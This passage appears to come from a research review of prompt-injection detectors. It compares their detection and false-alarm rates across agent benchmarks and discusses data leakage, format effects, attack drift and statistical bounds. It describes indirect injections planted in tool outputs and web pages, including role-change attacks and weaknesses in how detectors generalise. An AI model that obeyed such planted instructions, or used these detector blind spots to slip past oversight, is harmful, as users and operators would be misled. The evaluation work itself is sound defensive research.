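The office assistant's inputs could shift in at least five ways. The wording changes when the stranger asks politely for the payment instead of ordering it. The attack's goal changes when the planted line no longer asks for money but tells the mail agent to leave the caterer's invoice out of its summary. The subject changes when the company's lawyers start using the assistant and the inbox fills with contracts, where harmless sentences constantly state what somebody must do. The file format changes when an agent reads the bank's transaction history, where the stranger's sentence sits in one named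 field of a JSON record. The traffic also changes over time, as attackers drop phrases that have stopped working and the office adopts new tools.

These changes often occur together, but they can cause different errors. Shire and Kim test subject and format separately because format changes, such as wrapping a prompt in JSON, mainly produce false alarms. Biswas also chose test sets that each represent one kind of shift, which is why the miss rates in that study vary widely under a fixed threshold.

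### Testing detectors on an agent's own tool outputs

Teams usually choose a detector by its score on public benchmarks. Liu tested whether those scores carry over to the texts an agent receives, using fifteen detectors, two LLM judges and three benchmarks. *AgentDojo* (2024) simulates 97 tasks in which an agent works with email, banking, travel bookings and Slack messages. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. BIPIA, from *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023), plants instructions in external content. Liu used its emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

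Measuring false alarms requires tool outputs that are known to be harmless. AgentDojo includes the correct sequence of tool calls for every task, so Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded what the tools returned. The environment contained no planted attacks, so all 339 outputs are benign. The same procedure on 675 τ-bench tasks gave 1,533 benign outputs.

To obtain attacks, Liu placed one of AgentDojo's attack texts at every point where the benchmark lets an outsider write, then reran the same calls. Liu labeled an output as injected if it differed from the clean run and as benign if it was identical. The comparison works because only the planted text changed between runs.

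Liu had first labelled the outputs by searching each one for the attack text. But AgentDojo writes its outputs in YAML, which breaks long passages across lines, so the search missed every copy of one multi-line attack and labelled those outputs benign. A detector that caught the attack would have seemed to raise false alarms.

τ-bench has no built-in attacks. Liu added instructions from InjecAgent, a separate collection of 62 attacks, to product names, which a marketplace seller could write. This gave 584 injected outputs.

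The table shows each method's detection rate at 1% false alarms, with the threshold set separately on each benchmark. The last two columns give the share of harmless tasks that each method would block at a threshold of 0.5. Liu reports no blocked tasks on AgentDojo for the judges.

| Detector or judge | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA | Harmless tasks blocked, AgentDojo | Harmless tasks blocked, τ-bench |
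|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 17.5% | 67.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 61.1% | 21.9% | 4.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TestSavant-L | 27.8% | 24.5% | 16.3% | 10.3% | 3.4% |
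| JasperLS | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% | 97.9% | 99.6% |
| Sentinel v2 | 20.8% | 68.7% | 20.2% | 7.2% | 1.2% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 28.9% | 6.7% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% | 53.6% | 9.3% |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 7.6% | 30.1% | 1.4% | 34.0% | 2.8% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% | 20.9% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.4% | 12.4% | 6.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 69.1% | 80.3% |
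| Judge (Qwen, 7B) | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% | – | 9.0% |
| Judge (Llama, 8B) | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% | – | 9.6% |

PIGuard is by far the best detector on BIPIA but is nearly useless on AgentDojo. Its AUC on AgentDojo is still 0.83, and at its default threshold it catches 73.1% of the attacks, but it also flags 20.0% of the benign outputs. A threshold strict enough to prevent these false alarms lets almost every attack through. Prismor catches 72.2% of the attacks on AgentDojo but only 15.2% on τ-bench, while Sheltron catches 20.1% on AgentDojo and 95.2% on τ-bench.

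New attack texts within the same benchmark made much less difference. When Liu replaced the three AgentDojo attack templates used for these figures with five others, no method's detection rate changed by more than about 10 percentage points. Two of the five were variants of an original template, so this was a mild test.

The AgentDojo figures are imprecise. The test has 585 benign outputs, but they appear to be 195 outputs counted three times, once for each attack template. If so, a 1% false-alarm rate allows only one or two distinct outputs to score above the threshold, and a single unusual output can shift the threshold a long way. This is why Liu's 95% interval for the Llama judge runs from 26.6% to 75.2%. Differences of a few percentage points between detectors therefore mean little, but the gap between 2.1% and 82.2% is far too large to come from chance variation in the threshold.

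### Do the rankings carry over?

A benchmark could still be useful if it put detectors in the right order. Liu checked this with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every possible pair of detectors. If two benchmarks agree on which of the two is better, the pair is concordant, and if they disagree, it is discordant. Without ties, the coefficient for *n* detectors is

(concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

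The rank correlation coefficient is 1 when two benchmarks rank the detectors identically, −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Of the 105 possible pairs of the fifteen detectors, BIPIA and AgentDojo rank 53 in the same order and 52 in the opposite order, which gives a coefficient of 0.01. Tossing a coin would therefore pick the better of two detectors on AgentDojo about as well as comparing their BIPIA scores. AgentDojo and τ-bench rank 67 pairs in the same order, for a coefficient of 0.28, and the coefficient for BIPIA and τ-bench is 0.31.

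None of the three coefficients is statistically significant, but with fifteen detectors a coefficient would have to reach roughly 0.4 to be significant. The study therefore can't rule out a moderate relation between the two agent benchmarks. The detectors also aren't independent, since three come from ProtectAI and three from Meta.

The detectors' false-alarm rankings carried over much better. The coefficient between their false-alarm rates on the two agent benchmarks was 0.67, so roughly five in six pairs of detectors ranked in the same order on both. This helps operators, who can measure false alarms using only harmless tool outputs. Ordinary prose is not an adequate substitute for those outputs, however. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's benign outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's.

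The flagged outputs contained no instructions. PIGuard, for instance, gave a score of 1.00 to a message that only confirmed a password update. Liu counts a task as blocked when the detector flags any of its outputs, so tasks with more outputs are more likely to be blocked. AgentDojo's tasks produce 3.5 outputs on average. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 30.1% per output would block 1 − 0.699^3.5, or about 71% of tasks, close to the 69.1% that Liu measured. At 1% per output, the detector would still block about 3.4% of tasks.

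### What the training data explain

Liu's explanation is that a detector works on inputs that resemble its training inputs in form. The developers of PIGuard and Horizon-Labs publish enough about their training data for outsiders to check this.

PIGuard's training data contain 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, some with attacks and some without. They include 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half. Liu's main test used only attacks from the other half, none of which appear in PIGuard's data. But the attacks in both halves come from the same generator and are placed in the same kinds of emails and tables, so the unseen attacks still resembled PIGuard's training data. Its detection rate fell only from 97.9% on all the attacks to 95.1% on the unseen half.

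PIGuard's developers had also trained it on 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, as short prompts with no tool output around them. This let Liu compare familiar and unfamiliar attacks inside the same kind of τ-bench output. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those containing an unfamiliar attack. Training on an attack's text gave no visible advantage when the text around the attack was new.

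Horizon-Labs, by contrast, has training data that include five public datasets of instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Liu found no BIPIA attack, AgentDojo template or InjecAgent instruction in them, yet Horizon-Labs leads on both agent benchmarks.

*Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) found that ProtectAI's detector, which was trained on direct injections, worked on indirect attacks only when they explicitly told the model to ignore its instructions, whereas detectors trained on indirect injections did well. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that ProtectAI v2 caught 8% of indirect injections, with a false-alarm rate of 4.2%.

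This evidence gives limited support to Liu's conclusion that form, rather than overlap in attack texts, determines where a detector works. The comparison within PIGuard includes only nine unseen attacks. If one had been easy instead of hard, the 55.8% could have moved by about 11 points, so the comparison could miss a modest benefit from having seen an attack. The audit also found only exact copies, so it could have missed paraphrases of benchmark attacks.

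Other detectors fit the explanation less well. Sheltron's developers trained it on agent-style inputs, yet it caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's attacks. The larger Prompt Guard 2 had no such training, according to its documentation, yet it caught 69.4%. Prismor caught 72.2%, though its developers trained it only on prompt-level attacks. Liu explains Prismor's result by noting that AgentDojo's attacks are blunt orders addressed to the model, much like direct injections. That is plausible, but it means similar wording can make up for an unfamiliar setting, and an explanation that allows either kind of similarity is harder to refute.

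Horizon-Labs and PIGuard differ in input length as well as training data. Horizon-Labs reads up to 2,048 tokens, while Liu cut PIGuard's inputs off at 512, so PIGuard may never have received some of the attacks. This can't explain much of PIGuard's 2.1%, since Prismor had the same limit. But Liu compared finished products, and isolating the effect of form would require training one model on the same attacks in different surroundings.

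The benchmarks also have limits. Both agent benchmarks are simulations with tidy records, and Liu chose where to put the attacks in τ-bench. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that some of AgentDojo's attacks overwrite the content the agent needs, such as the bill it has to pay. An output that has lost its ordinary content is probably easier to flag than a real email with one planted line. Because the attacks were fixed in advance, Liu regards the detection rates as upper bounds. None of the three benchmarks includes messages between agents.

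### The same content in another format

Some of PIGuard's false alarms come from the format of its input. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs and gave PIGuard only the values, false alarms at the default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while detection hardly changed, going from 73.1% to 74.3%. Stripping the markup from software documentation cut PIGuard's false alarms on it from 24.6% to 5.6%.

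Sheltron accepts a tag that declares where a text comes from. When Liu tagged τ-bench's outputs as tool results instead of using the generic tag, Sheltron's false alarms dropped from 85.6% to 4.4%. An operator can easily make this kind of change, but it doesn't fix a detector that can't recognize unfamiliar attacks. With the field names removed, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's attacks at a 1% false alarm rate, and ProtectAI v2 caught 13.2%.

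In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the content constant on a much larger scale. They assembled 38,675 web pages with an injection, most built around injections found on live websites, and paired each with the same page without it. They then converted every page into three text formats: HTML, the code behind the page; Markdown, plain text with light markup; and an accessibility tree, an outline of the page's elements. A language model checked that the injection was still present in each version. They fine-tuned a 0.8-billion-parameter detector on these pairs.

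Chen and colleagues' figures imply that, at thresholds that gave about 1% false alarms, the detector caught about 97% of the injections in HTML but only about 83.5% in each of the other two formats. Its miss rate in those two formats was about six times as high, for the same attacks on the same pages. They had trained the detector on all three formats, so unfamiliarity can't be the reason. Attacks are harder to detect in some formats, which may also explain part of the difference between Liu's benchmarks. But difficulty alone would lower every detector's score and wouldn't reverse the ranking of PIGuard and Prismor.

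How well general models detect attacks also depends on the page's format. Chen and colleagues prompted GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, to look for injections in three versions of each page. It caught 73.7% of attacks in its best format, and 87.7% when an attack counted as caught if the model flagged any of the three versions. An operator who combined the results this way would also get the false alarms from all three.

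### Attacks with another goal

BIPIA sorts its attacks by goal, which let Liu look at each goal separately. Task-irrelevant attacks, which ask the model to do an unrelated, harmless task, were the hardest to catch. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA data, caught 93% of them, Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and no other method caught more than 20%. Sheltron caught 87% of the attacks that change how the model answers the user's question, but only 16% of those that ask the model to run harmful code.

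An LLM judge needs no labelled examples of attacks, so it might cope better with new goals. Liu gave each judge the user's request and one tool output, asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for, and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the score. On the agent benchmarks, the judges caught 54% to 78% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. The Llama judge can't have memorised AgentDojo, because the model's training data end six months before the benchmark appeared.

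On BIPIA, however, the Qwen judge caught 61% of the attacks that ask the model to run harmful code but only 1% of those that change the model's answer to the user. Liu's prompt asked about actions and told the judge not to flag ordinary requests between people, which may have excluded the second group. Liu tried no other prompt, so it is unclear how much of the failure is due to the judges and how much to the prompt.

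Giving a detector the user's request doesn't necessarily help either. Sheltron can take the request as an extra input, though its documentation doesn't describe this use. Adding the request raised its AUC on AgentDojo from 0.86 to 0.91, but the share of attacks it caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. On τ-bench's harmless outputs, its false-alarm rate at the default threshold rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron may not have been trained on input in this form.

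### Attacks that change over time

Most security datasets can't show how a detector's performance changes over time. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that a single snapshot cannot show drift however it is split, so the examples need dates. Piet and colleagues built a dataset with dates for jailbreak detection, containing 3,900 attacks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the first month and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the unchanged detector missed 4.2% of attacks over the whole test period, compared with 0.3% for a version they retrained every week.

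That decline is slow compared with the gaps between Liu's benchmarks, and part of it is simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are daily samples from just 76 texts on a website where people shared jailbreaks, drawn according to user votes. The study also covers direct jailbreaks from an early period, so its rate of decline may not apply to indirect injections today.

Detection suffered far more when the attacks changed suddenly. Piet and colleagues tried two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak that weren't in their dataset, and even the regularly retrained detector caught only 9% of one and 12% of the other.

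The features that make a detector accurate today may be the ones that become outdated fastest. Holzinger and Colletti compared many kinds of model on school portraits, product reviews and scientific abstracts. Models that relied on localised, highly distinctive features did best on data from the training period and declined fastest afterwards, while pretrained encoders left unchanged declined more gradually. But a model that declines more slowly can still miss more attacks. Piet and colleagues kept their Llama model fixed and trained only an output layer on the first month of data. This version caught 96.4% of jailbreaks at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 98.0% for the fully fine-tuned version.

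Chen and colleagues have dates for 30,552 distinct indirect injections that a deployed browser agent encountered between September 2025 and September 2026. They classified each by its type, its place on the page and its goal. The cumulative number of combinations grew from 481 at the end of 2025 to 614, which they take as a sign that attacks keep diversifying. This is weak evidence, because a cumulative total cannot fall, and rare combinations would keep turning up even if the mix of attacks stayed the same.

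The shift in the mix of attacks is more convincing. Attacks that try to give the agent a new role rose from 21.4% of the total in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026. But the collection includes only pages flagged by a language model or a list of telltale patterns, so it leaves out attacks that both overlooked. Someone could use the dates to train a detector on the 2025 injections and test it on those from 2026, but Chen and colleagues did not run that experiment.

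## What does a good held-out score show, and what does it leave open?

The larger Prompt Guard 2 did far better on Meta's own benchmark than on the three that Liu used. All of these scores can be right, because each measures the detector on texts from a different source. Developers often also report a score on examples they kept out of training, and how informative that score is depends on how they chose the examples.

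### What the score does establish

Suppose a detector flags 980 of 1,000 held-out attacks. If those attacks are independent draws from the sources that supplied the training data, 98% is an unbiased estimate of the detection rate on further draws from the same sources. Its standard error, for a detection rate *D* and *n* attacks, is

√(*D*(1 − *D*) / *n*) = √(0.98 × 0.02 / 1,000) ≈ 0.44 percentage points,

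so a 95% interval runs from about 97.1% to 98.9%. For an operator whose traffic really does come from those sources, this is a good forecast.

A good held-out score also shows that the classifier has done more than memorise the labels of its training examples. A large network can do that, but it would then do badly on new examples. Comparing the score with those of simpler methods can also show how much the classifier learned beyond them. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), hand-written rules caught 68.8% of the attacks, while a small language model caught 11.6% before fine-tuning and 99.4% after, so it had learned a good deal about those attacks beyond what the rules covered.

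But the formula contains only the detection rate and the number of attacks. Testing on 100,000 attacks from the same sources would shrink the interval to a tenth of its width, and the operator would still know no more about attacks from other sources.

### Three ways to split the data

Picking held-out examples at random is simplest, but it works badly when the data contain several versions of the same attack. This is common because developers often use a language model to write variations of their examples.

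Suppose a developer has 100 attacks on office assistants and four rewordings of each, for a total of 500 texts in 100 families of five. The developer randomly assigns 400 texts to the training set and 100 to the test set. Each text in the test set has four relatives, and each relative has about a 20% chance of also being in the test set. The chance that all four are there is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so nearly every test text has a relative in the training data.

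Now suppose that fine-tuning teaches the detector to recognise the families it has met and not much else. It catches every attack with a relative in training, but only 40% of attacks from new families. Its expected score on the random split is

0.9984 × 100% + 0.0016 × 40% ≈ 99.9%.

If the developer instead assigns whole families, with 80 in training and 20 in the test, the same procedure scores 40%. With only one rewording per attack, the random split would have given about 88%, so adding rewordings raises the random-split score even if the detector gets no better at catching new attacks.

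Real data show the same effect. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on records of agents' tool calls, many of which came from the same 80 tasks. One version received only the tool names, the length of each response and a number computed from the arguments. Its AUC fell from 0.898 with a random split to 0.640 when no task appeared in both the training and test sets. The AUC of a version that also read the content of the calls fell from 0.992 to 0.891. Zavrak explains that different tasks use different tools, so the first version could identify the task and apply the label its training records had. The lower figures are rough because a test set with a fifth of the tasks has only 16, but both scores fell far more than they should have if the detectors had learned what an attack is.

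A split by family requires a record of which text came from which, and public datasets often lack one. Developers then have to infer families from similarity. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, a report on a commercial detector, put two texts in the same group if they came from the same parent prompt or shared most of their five-character sequences. They run the test with a random split and again with whole groups kept together, and take the difference in F1 as a measure of leakage. F1 combines the detection rate *D* with the precision *P*, the share of flagged texts that really are attacks:

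F1 = 2*PD* / (*P* + *D*).

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The grouping catches copies and light edits, but it would probably put two texts that make the same request in different words into separate groups, like the two emails about moving Monday's meeting. A small difference in F1 therefore doesn't prove that little has leaked.

None of the test attacks for the detector with the 99.4% detection rate was a near-duplicate of a training text, and 79.9% of the four-word sequences in them were new. But the same attack templates appeared by design in both the training and test sets, inside different carrier texts. The score therefore shows that the detector recognises known templates in different carrier texts, but not whether it would recognise a new template.

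The strictest of the three methods is the leave-one-dataset-out test. The developer trains on all the datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. The detector then can't rely on familiar attacks or on the habits of whoever collected them, such as their choice of topics, their file format and their definition of an attack. With *K* datasets the developer has to train *K* detectors, which takes little compute for simple classifiers and a lot for large ones.

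Even this split can leak, because two collections may share few exact words and still consist of near-paraphrases of one jailbreak template, as *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) points out. Its audit therefore compares each dataset with all the others of its class, checking for shared 13-word sequences and for similar sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). Fourteen sources passed both checks.

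### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Max Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* contains the largest comparison of these methods for prompt attacks. It uses 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets cover injections, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets and plain requests for harmful content, along with harmless emails and chatbot prompts.

Fomin's classifiers are probes, simple linear classifiers that read a language model's internal activations while the model processes a text. Fomin used five-fold cross-validation for the usual kind of test, dividing all the texts at random into five parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other four. The leave-one-dataset-out test had 17 rounds, because Fomin merged one very small dataset with a similar one.

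| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

In cross-validation with the Llama model, a random attack scored below a random benign text about 1 time in 250. When the attack's dataset was left out of training, this happened about 1 time in 11, although the AUC of 0.912 may still sound good. An ordinary held-out test gave an AUC of 0.997, so it didn't reveal the problem any better than cross-validation did.

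Six of the datasets come with an official test portion, so Fomin could compare accuracy on each one with and without that dataset's own examples in the training data. The gaps ranged from 1 to 25 percentage points. Without those examples, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.7% on one mixed collection of attacks and harmless prompts, and from 94.5% to 69.1% on another. On the Enron emails, which are real business correspondence, it fell from 99.2% to 82.6%. These emails are all harmless, so every error is a false alarm, and the false alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. The two figures for each dataset come from different samples of it, so the smaller gaps may partly reflect differences between the samples.

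Cross-validation scores also did not show where a classifier would fail. The probes on Llama and on the smallest Qwen model both had AUCs above 0.99 in cross-validation. When InjecAgent, the collection that Liu used for τ-bench, was left out of training, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of its attacks and the Qwen probe caught none.

The pooled AUC may overstate the gap, because in a leave-one-dataset-out test each dataset's scores come from a different classifier, and pooling compares them as if they shared one scale. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) describe the resulting bias in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. Leaving out attacks lowers the share of attacks in the remaining training data, which lowers the scores the classifier then gives to the left-out attacks. Leaving out benign texts raises that share, and with it the scores of the left-out benign texts.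 On random data, where the AUC should be 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) also calls pooling "very risky" for estimating an AUC.

Eleven of Fomin's datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so the share of attacks changed from round to round. But Fomin gave both classes equal total weight in training, which should remove much of this effect. Pooling can't explain the drops on single datasets, because one classifier produced all the scores for each dataset. Within the mixed datasets, the AUC ranged from 0.994 down to 0.655. The overall gap is therefore real, though its size is somewhat uncertain.

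In other respects, the test may be too easy. When Fomin left out one of the two collections of harmful requests at a time, the other stayed in the training data, and accuracy on the omitted collections averaged 71.1%. When he left out both, it fell to 44.6%. For indirect injections, leaving out the whole category made almost no further difference (62.3% against 61.6%). The test's difficulty therefore depends on what other data the developer has collected.

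### When knowing the source is nearly enough

A classifier can do well in cross-validation by recognising where a text came from. To test how easy that is, Fomin trained a second classifier to identify each text's dataset. It was right 89.1% of the time from the raw activations and 96.6% from sparse features, against a baseline of 5.6% for 18 datasets. An additional network produces sparse features by re-expressing the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, to make each one easier to interpret.

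A detector could score well on Fomin's data just by recognising which dataset each text comes from. If it gave every text the more common label in its dataset, it would correctly label every text in the eleven datasets that have only one label, and about 90% of the texts overall, without being able to recognise an attack. It would have no basis for labelling texts from a new dataset.

To find out which features depend on particular datasets, Fomin defines the retention of a feature *j* as

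*r*_j = min over *i* of *w*_j^(−*i*) / *w*_j,

where *w*_j is the weight that the classifier gives the feature after training on all the datasets, and *w*_j^(−*i*) is its weight after training without dataset *i*. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier. Without the first dataset its weight is 1.9, without the second 1.8, and without the third 0.06. The ratios are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.03, and the retention is the smallest, 0.03. The feature's apparent value came almost entirely from the third dataset. A negative retention means that leaving out some dataset turned evidence for an attack into evidence against one.

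Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is at most 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama and 22 (44%) for Gemma. For Llama, the share falls to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56% with 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active much more often in attacks than in benign texts, so a simple check of how well each feature separates the classes would not have flagged them.

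Low retention shows that a feature depends on one dataset, but not that the feature is spurious. If only one dataset contained attacks in several languages, a feature that detected them would lose most of its weight without that dataset, even though it responded to a real property of the attacks. The measure can't distinguish such a feature from one that responds to the dataset's formatting.

### Why removing the shortcuts doesn't help

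If these shortcuts caused the gap, removing them should improve the leave-one-dataset-out result. Fomin removed all 14 from the Llama classifier, and the average AUC across the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. AUC rose 2.8 points on one dataset and fell 2.4 on another. Other features evidently carried much of the same information, and Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

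In a broader intervention before training, Fomin erased the 16 directions in the Llama activations that best distinguish the datasets. Overall accuracy fell by 1.75 points, whereas erasing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02. Results on individual datasets changed much more, with detection rising by 21.4 points on a collection of email injections and falling by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Some of what distinguishes the datasets also distinguishes attacks from benign texts, so a developer can't simply erase the differences between datasets without losing information that helps detect attacks.

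This was one of seven standard remedies that Fomin tried. The others included training against a second network that tries to guess the dataset, several ways of giving more weight to small datasets or rare categories, balancing the classes, and removing the shortcut features from the Gemma classifier. The best one gained 0.7 points, compared with a gap of 8 points or more. Fomin tuned these methods only moderately, so a better-tuned version of one might do more.

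All of this concerns probes, and the gap could be larger or smaller for a fine-tuned detector. But training favors relying on a text's source in both cases, because the source predicts the label so well in data like these.

### A high score beside a high false-alarm rate

In PIDS-Bench, Shire and Kim tested fine-tuned detectors on held-out texts and in several stress tests. The main collection has 35,000 texts, about half of them attacks. All paraphrases and disguised versions of one source text stay on the same side of the split. Shire and Kim trained DeBERTa, a smaller encoder called DistilBERT, and a word-frequency classifier on 27,093 of the texts, five times each with different random starting points. The figures below are averages over those five runs at a threshold of 0.5.

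| Detector | F1, held-out test | False alarms, ordinary benign texts | False alarms, hard benign texts from public sources | False alarms, hard benign texts written for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Word frequencies | 0.966 | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |

By the usual standard, DeBERTa is an excellent detector, with an F1 of 0.986 to 0.992 (95% interval from resampling the test texts). But it raises false alarms about 25 times as often on harmless texts about security, prompts or instructions as on ordinary benign texts.

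Shire and Kim drew 872 of the hard benign texts from three public collections of chatbot conversations and instructions, choosing them by topic without looking at any detector's output. Two people independently labelled a sample of 200 from the full hard benign set and agreed on 199 about whether the text was benign, so mislabelled attacks can't explain a false-alarm rate of 31%. DeBERTa flagged 37.0% of the texts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which was absent from its training data, but 18.3% and 4.7% of those from the other two collections. Those two had supplied some of its benign training examples, in paraphrased form. Part of the difference comes from phrasing, since texts phrased like instructions drew more false alarms in every collection.

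These are stress tests. The rate would be much lower in an office whose emails seldom mention security, but it might not be at a software company whose engineers often discuss prompts.

No threshold gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 on the held-out test and at most 10% false alarms on the hard benign texts from public sources. Shire and Kim tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002, for every detector and training run. Among the thresholds that met the F1 target, the lowest false-alarm rates averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa, 27.7% for DistilBERT and 24.1% for the word-frequency classifier. Changing the threshold failed because many hard benign texts scored too high. In the one DeBERTa run that they examined, 32.1% of all the hard benign texts scored 0.9 or higher, far above any reasonable threshold. Adding hard benign texts to the training data barely lowered DeBERTa's false-alarm rate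 on those from public sources.

The second target can be met on its own. ProtectAI v2, which Shire and Kim tested as released, flagged 8.3% of the same texts at its default threshold, but it caught only 85.8% of the held-out attacks, for an F1 of 0.904. The comparison isn't quite fair to ProtectAI, because it was trained on other data, while the three PIDS-Bench detectors were trained on examples from the test's own sources.

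Held-out examples were also a poor guide to choosing the threshold. In each training run, Shire and Kim chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on a separate set of validation texts. For DeBERTa, the thresholds from the five runs were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904, yet F1 on the test set hardly varied. Very few texts from familiar sources score in the middle, so almost any threshold sorts them equally well. Texts from unfamiliar sources may well score in the middle, where the choice between 0.01 and 0.904 could matter a great deal.

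### Misses in a new subject, and disguises the detector knew

In another stress test, Shire and Kim took harmless texts from medicine, law, finance and programming, and had a language model write attacks in the vocabulary of each field. DistilBERT caught at least 99% of the attacks in medicine, law and finance, but only 43.5% of those in programming. It also flagged 25.4% of the harmless legal texts, though that rate varied widely between training runs. Used as a filter, it would let attacks through to a programming assistant and block ordinary legal documents.

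An operator of a programming assistant who relied on the held-out test would also have chosen the wrong classifier. DistilBERT scored 0.983 on that test, and the word-frequency classifier scored 0.966. But on attacks written in programming vocabulary, the word-frequency classifier caught 91.6%, more than twice DistilBERT's share, and raised fewer false alarms.

In one stress test, all three detectors caught between 96% and 99% of 405 attacks disguised by changing individual characters. But the training data already contained the same types of disguise, applied to other attacks, so this result is another held-out score. It leaves open how the detectors would handle a new type of disguise.

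The split by family has a similar limit, because the same language model generated 23.8% of the test texts and part of the training data. Keeping families together stops rewordings of one attack from appearing in both sets, but the model's style remains in both. DeBERTa's F1 was 0.997 on the generated texts and 0.983 on the rest. The word-frequency classifier, which presumably gains most from uniform wording, scored 0.996 and 0.947.

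### What a perfect score is worth

Some defences have a perfect score on every attack in their test. *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2025) reports such a score for a chatbot that other agents protect. In one version, a coordinator agent reads each request and either refuses it or passes it to the chatbot. In the other, a guard agent checks the chatbot's answer before the user receives it. These agents are prompted language models rather than fine-tuned classifiers, but the same statistics apply to a perfect score from either.

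The defences stopped every attack in 200 runs, which came from 55 distinct attacks. The paper reports 400 attack instances and complete mitigation, but its results show that the other 200 runs had the defence switched off.

No failures in the test doesn't mean a failure rate of zero. If each attack independently gets through with probability *q*, the chance of no failures in *n* attacks is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which that chance is 5%:

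*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

A perfect held-out score puts an upper bound on the classifier's failure rate. If the true rate were above that bound, a perfect score would have been less than 5% likely. The bound depends heavily on what counts as one independent attack.

| What the calculation counts | *n* | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All runs, including those without a defence | 400 | 0.75% |
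| All defended runs | 200 | 1.5% |
| Distinct attacks | 55 | 5.3% |
| Defended runs of the two multi-agent versions | 100 | 3.0% |
| Distinct attacks on those two versions | 30 | 9.5% |

The first row is a mistake, since a run without a defence can't test one. The last two rows are included because half of the defended runs tested a third defence, a filter made of hand-written rules. The coordinator alone faced 15 distinct attacks, which gives a bound of 18%.

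Whether to count runs or distinct attacks depends on how alike the repeats are. If a defence always treats the same attack the same way, repeating it adds no information. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a sliding scale for related test questions: with perfectly correlated results each group counts as one observation, and with uncorrelated results every question counts separately. A standard formula for the effective number of observations is

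*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *m* is the average number of runs per attack and *ρ* the correlation between runs of the same attack. Here *m* is 200/55, or about 3.6. A correlation of 0.5 would give about 86 effective observations and a bound of 3.4%.

The true correlation is probably higher. Hossain and colleagues break down the results for the undefended chatbots by type of attack, and for every type the numbers of cases and successful attacks are both multiples of ten, as they would be if repeats of an attack always ended the same way. That makes 5.3% a better figure than 1.5%. The usual standard error doesn't help because it is zero when there are no failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several ways of calculating intervals for grouped questions, and only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups was reliable at every sample size.

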